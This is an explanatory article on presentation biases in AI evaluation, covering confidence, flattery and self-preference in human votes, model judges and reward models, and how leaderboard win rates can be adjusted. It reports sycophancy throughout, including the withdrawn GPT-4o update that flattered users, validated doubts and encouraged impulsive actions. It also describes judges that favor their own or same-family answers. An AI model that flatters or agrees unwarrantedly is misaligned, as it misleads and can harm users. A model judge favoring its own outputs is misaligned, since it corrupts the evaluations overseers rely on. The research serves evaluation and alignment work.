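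A second test attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. At full strength, a version of the correction built for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. Developers would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

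Neither Arena nor SEAL Showdown has described an adjustment that includes a term for confidence, and none of the thirteen features that Zilinskas and colleagues tested on Compar:IA votes measures it. Other leaderboards may have tried adjusting for it. Arena is probably closest to having the necessary data, since its factuality ranking already estimates whether individual claims are true, but it would still need to measure how confidently each answer states them.

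## Flattery in human votes, model judges and reward models

Agreeing with the user, like sounding confident, improves some answers and worsens others. A chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Researchers call agreement or praise sycophancy when the situation doesn't warrant it. In the most direct paired test, model judges strongly preferred flattering answers and people did not, although people did prefer them in other studies.

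### Rewriting each answer twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: flattery, length, list structure, jargon and vagueness. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o then produced the answers in three steps:

1. It answered the question as helpfully as it could.
2. It rewrote the answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, with an instruction not to go over the top.
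3. It rewrote the agreeable version to take out whatever was there to please the user.

The judge compares the answers from steps 2 and 3 and never sees the original, so incidental changes to grammar, vocabulary or length occur in both and should roughly cancel.

The content can still change if the agreeable rewrite adds a fair point in the user's favor and the next rewrite deletes it along with the compliments. Also, the published prompt for removing list structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the results for structure mean little.

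The judges were three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. The human standard was the majority verdict of three raters.

### Skew and disagreement

The model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, people chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The human figure comes from 85 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between people and the model judges. Between two language models, an 80% win rate would correspond to a lead of 241 Elo points.

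The skew rate shows how often a judge favors a feature, but not whether it does so on the same pairs as people. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also report a disagreement rate, which they call miscalibration. It is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority pick different versions. Suppose a judge picks the version with the feature in a share s of pairs and people do so in a share h. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they disagree on a share

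s(1 − h) + h(1 − s).

Reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs, and they actually disagreed on more than 50%. The reward models therefore chose jargon too often, and their choices did not predict which technical answers people would accept.

For flattery, h is about one half, so the formula gives about one half whatever the judge's skew rate. The reward models did only a little better than that, disagreeing with people on 40.6% of the flattery pairs.

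The human majority is a poor standard for flattery because the raters' agreement was about what chance would produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three people who choose at random between two answers are unanimous a quarter of the time, so they would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. The raters' agreement averaged 74.1% on flattery, compared with 85.7% on vagueness. A human skew rate of 50% could therefore mean that people don't care about flattery, or that some like it and others dislike it.

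On the other features, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. The model judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness.

### Retraining on pairs in which the biased answer loses

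To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the models' own training data in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer and left the preference label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 such pairs for flattery and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other features.

Average disagreement with people across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew rates and the human ones fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The next table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

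| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Nearly all of the reduction in disagreement comes from vagueness and jargon. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers supplied the human judgments. The largest reduction, on vagueness, is therefore in disagreement with raters who knew the purpose of the experiment.

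For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though the interval is wide enough that it may have fallen. The reward models already favored flattery slightly less than people did, and retraining seems to have widened that gap. The method sets no target level for a feature. The feature loses in every new pair, so training lowers its score whether it started too high or too low.

The new pairs are also an inefficient way to teach a reward model about flattery. Let d be the winner's lead in quality and f the extra score that the reward model gives for flattery. The usual training loss is then

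−ln σ(d − f),

and the strength of the push on f is σ(f − d). If f is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the push is 0.62. If the winner leads by 3, it is only 0.08, because the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. Pairs that show the same answer with and without flattery, labeled by people, would have more effect. They would also give training a target, because people would sometimes pick the flattering version.

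Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained only the four reward models. The biggest gap, in the commercial models that chose flattery 75–85% of the time as judges, remains uncorrected.

### Human votes for agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that people reward agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used these features in a logistic regression to predict which answer crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, or about 42 Elo points between otherwise evenly matched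 models.

Much of this agreement may have been deserved. To check, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took three sets of human choices and had a language model rate how far each answer challenged or validated the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. "Stakes" is how consequential the user's claim was.

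| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap at low stakes | Gap at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, compared with 75–85% for the model judges. The comparison is rough because the Arena answers also differed in content.

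Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits the Arena votes less well than the other two datasets. The Arena gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships, the largest Arena gap they tabulate. For that kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

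#### Experiments with personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated the validating replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the same source again. After the live chat, people whose chatbot had validated them were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

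The other replies in these experiments disapproved of the user, so the result could reflect people disliking criticism more than liking praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In one of its experiments, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots: one that supported their view, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive chatbot. The published test statistic implies that the other two drew about 25% and 20%, so the supportive chatbot was at least twice as popular as the neutral one.

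People who chose the supportive chatbot tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

### Type of flattery, personal stake and length of exchange

These results might differ from those of Bharadwaj and colleagues because the studies used different kinds of flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreement with a false claim from praise of the user, and an answer can contain either without the other. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), readers rated other people's conversations with chatbots. Their ratings fell into three groups, each related differently to how much the readers trusted the chatbot and wanted to use it. The two figures in each cell come from two samples of about 290 people.

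| Kind of behavior | Correlation with trust | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |

A rewrite that mirrors the user, agrees and adds a compliment could both please and annoy readers, which would produce a skew rate near 50%. Model judges may not penalize the flattery as annoyed readers would.

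People seem to favor a reply more for supporting their feelings or conduct than for its tone. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like and found no significant difference in its rated quality. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

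Personal stake is another plausible explanation. The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues hadn't asked the questions and may not have shared the opinions. An answer that validates contempt for modern art may please one rater and irritate another, which would also explain why they agreed so little. They also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more critical than someone who clicks a button in an arena.

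Sharma and colleagues found a similar result with crowdworkers who judged replies to someone else's misconception. The crowdworkers compared a reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that explained the error. They generally preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognize. They had no internet access, so some of their votes for the wrong reply may have been honest mistakes.

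However, a personal stake in the answer doesn't fully explain the preference for agreement. In data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, this preference grew with the stakes on Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions, and shrank as the stakes rose in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request. That fits the explanation, but the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, validation raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when people imagined someone else's conflict, but by only 0.46 when they discussed their own. Imagining oneself as the user may be enough to make validation attractive.

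The same figures suggest that flattery can work without a long exchange, since the imagined conflicts involved a single reply and the real ones eight turns. The preference also seems to last. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most of the 1,364 participants talked to an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the supportive chatbot felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the gap grew even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

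The evidence suggests that people's preference for flattery depends on both the type of flattery and their personal stake in the question. People like being told they were right about their own lives, and care much less when a chatbot agrees with a stranger's opinion. None of these studies tested this directly by showing the same pair of answers to both the person who asked and a bystander.

### From preferences to trained models

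A language model can pick up a bias toward agreement from the reward model used to train it. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the bias, because the corrections gave no explanation and the agreeing replies were the most persuasive of 4,096 drafts. The reward model usually scored corrections with an explanation higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

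The researchers also found a simple partial remedy. When they added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, the same reward model selected fewer sycophantic drafts.

A model judge's instructions can increase sycophancy in a model trained on its scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that an earlier screening had linked to sycophancy. The prompt didn't mention agreement, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They trained a small Llama model on scores from judges that used these rubrics. Its rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favored the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The effect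 was small but appeared for all 20 values. Among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after each training stage of three open models. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After the earlier stage of training on examples of good answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training.

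This doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because existing chatbots often write the example answers and may have picked up the habit from their own preference training. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence up to October 2026 in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

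The same review describes an experiment in which other researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. A reader can tell a friendly tone from unwarranted agreement, but training a model for one may also produce the other.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous."

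OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

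Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behavior. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

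OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI hasn't published the A/B figures, so the strength of the users' preference is unknown. But a favorable average can easily hide this kind of harm. Suppose users prefer an update in 54% of ordinary conversations, and one conversation in fifty involves a delusion or a plan for revenge. If every user in those conversations rejected the update, its overall win rate would still be about 53%. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that many of those users would instead approve of it.

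That same month, LMArena added a term for cheerful tone to the regression, but such a term would not have solved the problem, because a calm answer can endorse a delusion. An evaluator would need to measure agreement separately for valid and invalid claims. This is feasible, but counting words is not enough. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built first assesses whether the user's claim is valid and then how far the answer challenges it. Its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.

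After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with behavior, such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. It said it would also give more weight to hands-on testing and add an optional early-access phase for users.

OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when it collects feedback, but this may not be enough to discourage flattery. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently rated the supportive chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. Over the same period, they were less satisfied with their conversations with other people, which ratings of the chatbot would not measure.

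## Model judges and familiar style

A model judge may favor an answer because its wording resembles what the judge would have written. Unlike flattery or bold text, familiarity depends on the judge as well as the answer, because the same text may be predictable to one model but not to another. If a benchmark uses only one judge, this preference can raise the scores of the judge model and closely related models.

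### Familiarity, recognition and quality

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a language model by its perplexity. As the model reads, it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose the answer is "Drink more water," and the judge gives the three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. "Imbibe more water" gives the same advice, but if the first word has a probability of 0.001 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 20.

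Models can usually predict their own writing easily, and this familiarity could explain self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own model's answers. The judge might also recognize its own work and favor it for that reason. Or the answers may be better, in which case the preference isn't a bias. The first two explanations can overlap, since a model might recognize its own text by how predictable it is.

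The familiarity explanation comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest of any judge's, but some of it could arise without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so some of the votes against it may have been careless.

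Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the comparisons by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of six open judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges showed about the same preference whether or not one of the answers was their own. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test left out the judge with the strongest self-preference.

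Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed instead that models favor their own outputs because they recognize them. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with it. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

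In another test, Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. When the labels were swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored the summary with their own name on it on one of the two news datasets, even though the other model had written it. Llama 2 showed no clear effect, and neither did any judge on the second dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. Fine-tuning also made the judges more confident in general, which could have raised both their recognition and self-preference scores.

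### Votes for another model's worse answer

A judge may choose its own bad answer simply because it can't tell the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this error from self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how often the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. Any extra votes for the judge's own answer count as self-preference.

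The table gives five of their results. The last column is the difference in percentage points.

| Judge | Test | Questions | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
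| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU, multiple choice | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. But judges differed widely, and the average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favors other models' worse answers over its own. These offset the results for larger Qwen and Llama models, several of which still favored their own answers by 10 to 23 points. The estimates for these larger models often rest on few questions because strong models make few mistakes.

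GPT-4 voted for worse summaries less often when they were its own than when they were another model's, which casts doubt on the earlier evidence from news summaries. But only GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse, and its errors could have affected the result.

The substitute answers came from models that failed on the same question. This doesn't guarantee that the models were equally able overall, but the judges and their substitutes had similar win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer, the results were similar but less precise.

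Their method also helps explain a conflicting result about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate three outside judges give it. For Qwen2.5 models compared with Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 41.7 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. They concluded that larger judges are less biased. But a judge that chose at random would give itself a win rate of 50%, far more than a very weak model deserves. In the table, the same small model picks the worse answer half the time, regardless of which model wrote it. Its high score therefore probably reflects poor judgment rather than self-preference.

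### Matching answers on perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference remains when answers are about equally predictable. Their judges checked one answer at a time against yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was whether a program passes a particular test, so the researchers could establish the correct verdict by running the program. They then calculated

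ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

GPT-5 passed 38.0% of its own failures but an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20, where 1 means no self-preference. Some of this gap may arise because a strong model's errors are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

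For nine open-weight judges, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the answers by their perplexity to the judge and divided them into four equal groups. Only the most predictable group contained enough of the judges' own answers for a reliable estimate. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. The table gives the ratios, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Own answers the judge recognized | Own answers it didn't recognize |
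|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

When responses were matched on perplexity, self-preference was clear on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, slight in HealthBench's medical conversations, and absent on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. The LiveCodeBench result suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. But the matching is rough, so even within the most predictable quarter of programs, a judge's own may still be more predictable than the rest.

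The recognition results for LiveCodeBench are more striking, because judges were lenient toward their own programs only when they recognized them. However, the researchers didn't adjust for perplexity and recognition together. Length could also matter, because recognized programs may have been longer and harder to check. Across all twelve judges, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs to 5.32 for the longest.

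### Preference for the same model family

If familiarity matters, judges should also favor answers from closely related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested this in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) with four open-weight model families. Judges from every family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with draws counted as half a win.

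| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other three families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Judges favored their own model family by an average of 6.7 percentage points (5.3 to 8.4), or about 47 Elo points, compared with other judges of the same answers. This may be an underestimate, because 55% of the verdicts changed with answer order and counted as draws. The comparison is needed because a judge's own verdicts can be misleading. The Qwen judge seems strongly biased because it gave its family 62%, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. The Yi judge seems neutral, yet it gave Yi's answers more wins than any other judge did.

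The advantage of answers from the judge's own model family didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to the regression for 248 comparisons. The judge typically assigned these answers a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other answers. This familiarity explained more of the advantage, as adding predictability to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, or from 52 Elo points to 20.

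This is good evidence that family preference and familiarity go together, but not that familiarity causes the preference. Related models may share standards as well as writing habits. For example, models in a family trained to state assumptions before answering would write such answers, and as judges they would both reward them and find them predictable. The researchers also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

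#### Medical answers ranked by eight judges

Newer commercial models show self-preference too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. This controls for the answer's quality, because both figures describe the same answer.

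On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them (1.18 to 1.26). All eight favored their own answers, by 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B up to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges' scores aren't fully comparable, because the best answers have little room to move up. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its score of 0.97 was close to the maximum.

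Showing each answer's author to the judges slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions, so hiding names is not an effective remedy. This result differs from the label-swapping experiment, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sometimes favored summaries labeled with their own names.

Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's rankings of its own answers. Assuming that both judges in a family count equally, the average would have been only about 0.6 if the other model had been neutral, so models must have favored answers from the other model in their family almost as much as their own.

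The design can't show whether a judge is wrong when it rates its own answer higher than the other judges do. The other judges might have missed a real strength, and the physicians reviewing the answers have not finished.

### How well the adjustments work

With judges from several families, an evaluator can estimate family preference and subtract it, much as Arena does for models that share a maker with earlier turns of a conversation. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

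ln [P / (1 − P)] = β_A − β_B + f(m_A − m_B),

where m is 1 if an answer comes from the judge's own family and 0 otherwise, and f is the strength of family preference. If Qwen supplies the only judge, the data can't identify f, because a bonus for Qwen's answers looks the same as higher quality. Judges from other families provide the missing comparison. But a single f assumes that all judges favor their relatives equally, and the results above suggest that they don't.

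Adding a term for perplexity would be riskier. Many commercial providers don't release the probabilities needed to calculate it, and predictability can be a sign of quality. The correct sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is more predictable than the same sentence with "Lyon." *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Removing the whole effect of perplexity could therefore penalize models for being accurate or coherent.

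Rewriting answers in a common style reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair. When the answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. When they were rewritten in a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points. The researchers checked that the rewrites had similar overall meaning, but this check could miss small changes in content.

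Outside judges remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but they aren't necessarily accurate. The three outside judges that Chen and colleagues used as their standard agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Models from different companies may also share training data or be trained on one another's output, so an answer may still be familiar to an outside judge.

Mixed panels dilute self-preference. If one of four judges gives a related model an extra 6.7 percentage points and the evaluator averages their verdicts, the advantage falls to about 1.7 points. It disappears if another judge favors the opponent by the same amount. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, none of the reductions for individual models was statistically significant.

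The remaining ratio of 4.18 probably isn't all self-preference, since GPT-5 has only one of the five votes. The panel passed Gemma 27B's failures less often than other models' (a ratio of 0.41). Both figures may partly reflect how hard each model's errors are to spot. Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes, and voting can't correct those.

The choice of panel can affect many individual verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the competitors, and the outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these differences may come from the judges' sensitivity to the order of the responses rather than family preference. A sensible precaution is to use judges from several families, exclude those from either competitor's family where possible, and report how the ranking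 changes when each judge is left out.

### Familiar style and human raters

There is little direct evidence that people favor familiar styles. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites 2025 research that found a preference for familiar text, which it called "typicality bias," in human preference data. That research partly attributes the narrow range of styles in post-trained models' writing to this bias. If training on such data also taught models to reward familiar text, post-trained judges should show a stronger preference for it. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable while barely changing its preferences as a judge.

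Text that a language model finds predictable may not feel familiar to a human reader, who has read far less text and different kinds of it. In the Chatbot Arena data that Wataoka and colleagues analyzed, people's choices depended less on perplexity than most model judges' choices did. The French voters' preference for varied vocabulary may even mean that they favored less predictable text, because repeated words are usually easier to predict. A direct test would be to show people the same content in familiar and unfamiliar styles, and compare regular chatbot users with people who seldom use chatbots.

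## What presentation effects do to reported alignment gains

Developers often claim that a new model is better aligned by citing its win rate, which is how often people or a model judge preferred its answers to an older model's. "Aligned" usually means some mixture of helpful, honest and harmless, and a vote doesn't show which of these qualities the judge rewarded, if any. An evaluator can adjust the win rate for presentation, but the size of the adjustment depends on choices that can't be made from the votes alone. Models that judges rated as much improved have sometimes shown small gains, or losses, on direct tests of knowledge and safety.

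### Correcting a 57% win rate

Suppose that a new model beats its predecessor in 57% of comparisons, and that its answers are usually one standard deviation ahead on bold text. In the French votes, a lead of that size went with 11% higher odds of winning in the regression with all thirteen features, and 19% higher odds in the regression with formatting alone. To remove the advantage, the evaluator divides the odds by 1.11 or 1.19:

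- The raw odds are 57 / 43 = 1.326.
- With the 11% estimate, the odds become 1.326 / 1.11 = 1.194, a win rate of 54.4%.
- With the 19% estimate, they become 1.326 / 1.19 = 1.114, a win rate of 52.7%.

On the Elo scale, the lead of 49 points shrinks to 31 or 19.

Neither figure measures the true gain. The 54.4% still includes any advantage from length or vocabulary, while the 52.7% excludes the advantage from bold and part of the advantage from length. If the new model uses bold mainly when it has more to say, both corrections also remove gains that come from content, which is the omitted-variable problem again.

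More votes wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The 95% intervals that Zilinskas and colleagues report translate into adjusted win rates of 53.9% to 54.9% for the full regression and 52.0% to 53.3% for the formatting one. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of regression matters more here than sampling error in the bold estimate. (The 57% has a margin of error too, about three points if it comes from 1,000 votes.)

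The effect of formatting also varies by topic. When Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the formatting regression separately for each topic, the estimate for bold text was 15% for education and 64% for politics and government. In the example, the education estimate gives the new model a win rate of 53.5%, while the politics estimate gives 44.7%, which would put it behind its predecessor. Estimates for the smaller topics are imprecise, so the extremes probably exaggerate the real variation.

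#### Several features at once

Now suppose the new model also uses more headers and lists, by one standard deviation each. An evaluator might look up the effect of each feature and remove the effects one after another. The result depends on where the three estimates come from.

| Estimates for bold, headers and lists | Combined change in odds | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature fitted alone | +81% | 42.2% |
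| All five formatting features fitted together | +38% | 48.9% |
| All thirteen features fitted together | +21% | 52.4% |

Subtracting a separately fitted estimate for each of the three features turns a clear win into a clear loss. The features overlap, so this subtracts their shared effect more than once.

The evaluator should instead take every coefficient from a single regression and subtract the total:

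adjusted log-odds = raw log-odds − (γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …),

where d is the new model's average lead on a feature, in standard deviations. The sum has to include every feature in that regression. The 52.4% in the table leaves out ten of the thirteen, and would be too generous if the new model also gained from, say, longer answers. It is better still to fit the regression to the evaluation's own votes.

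### When both models share a style

If both models use the same amount of bold on the same prompts, d is zero and there is nothing to subtract, however strongly the judge favors bold.

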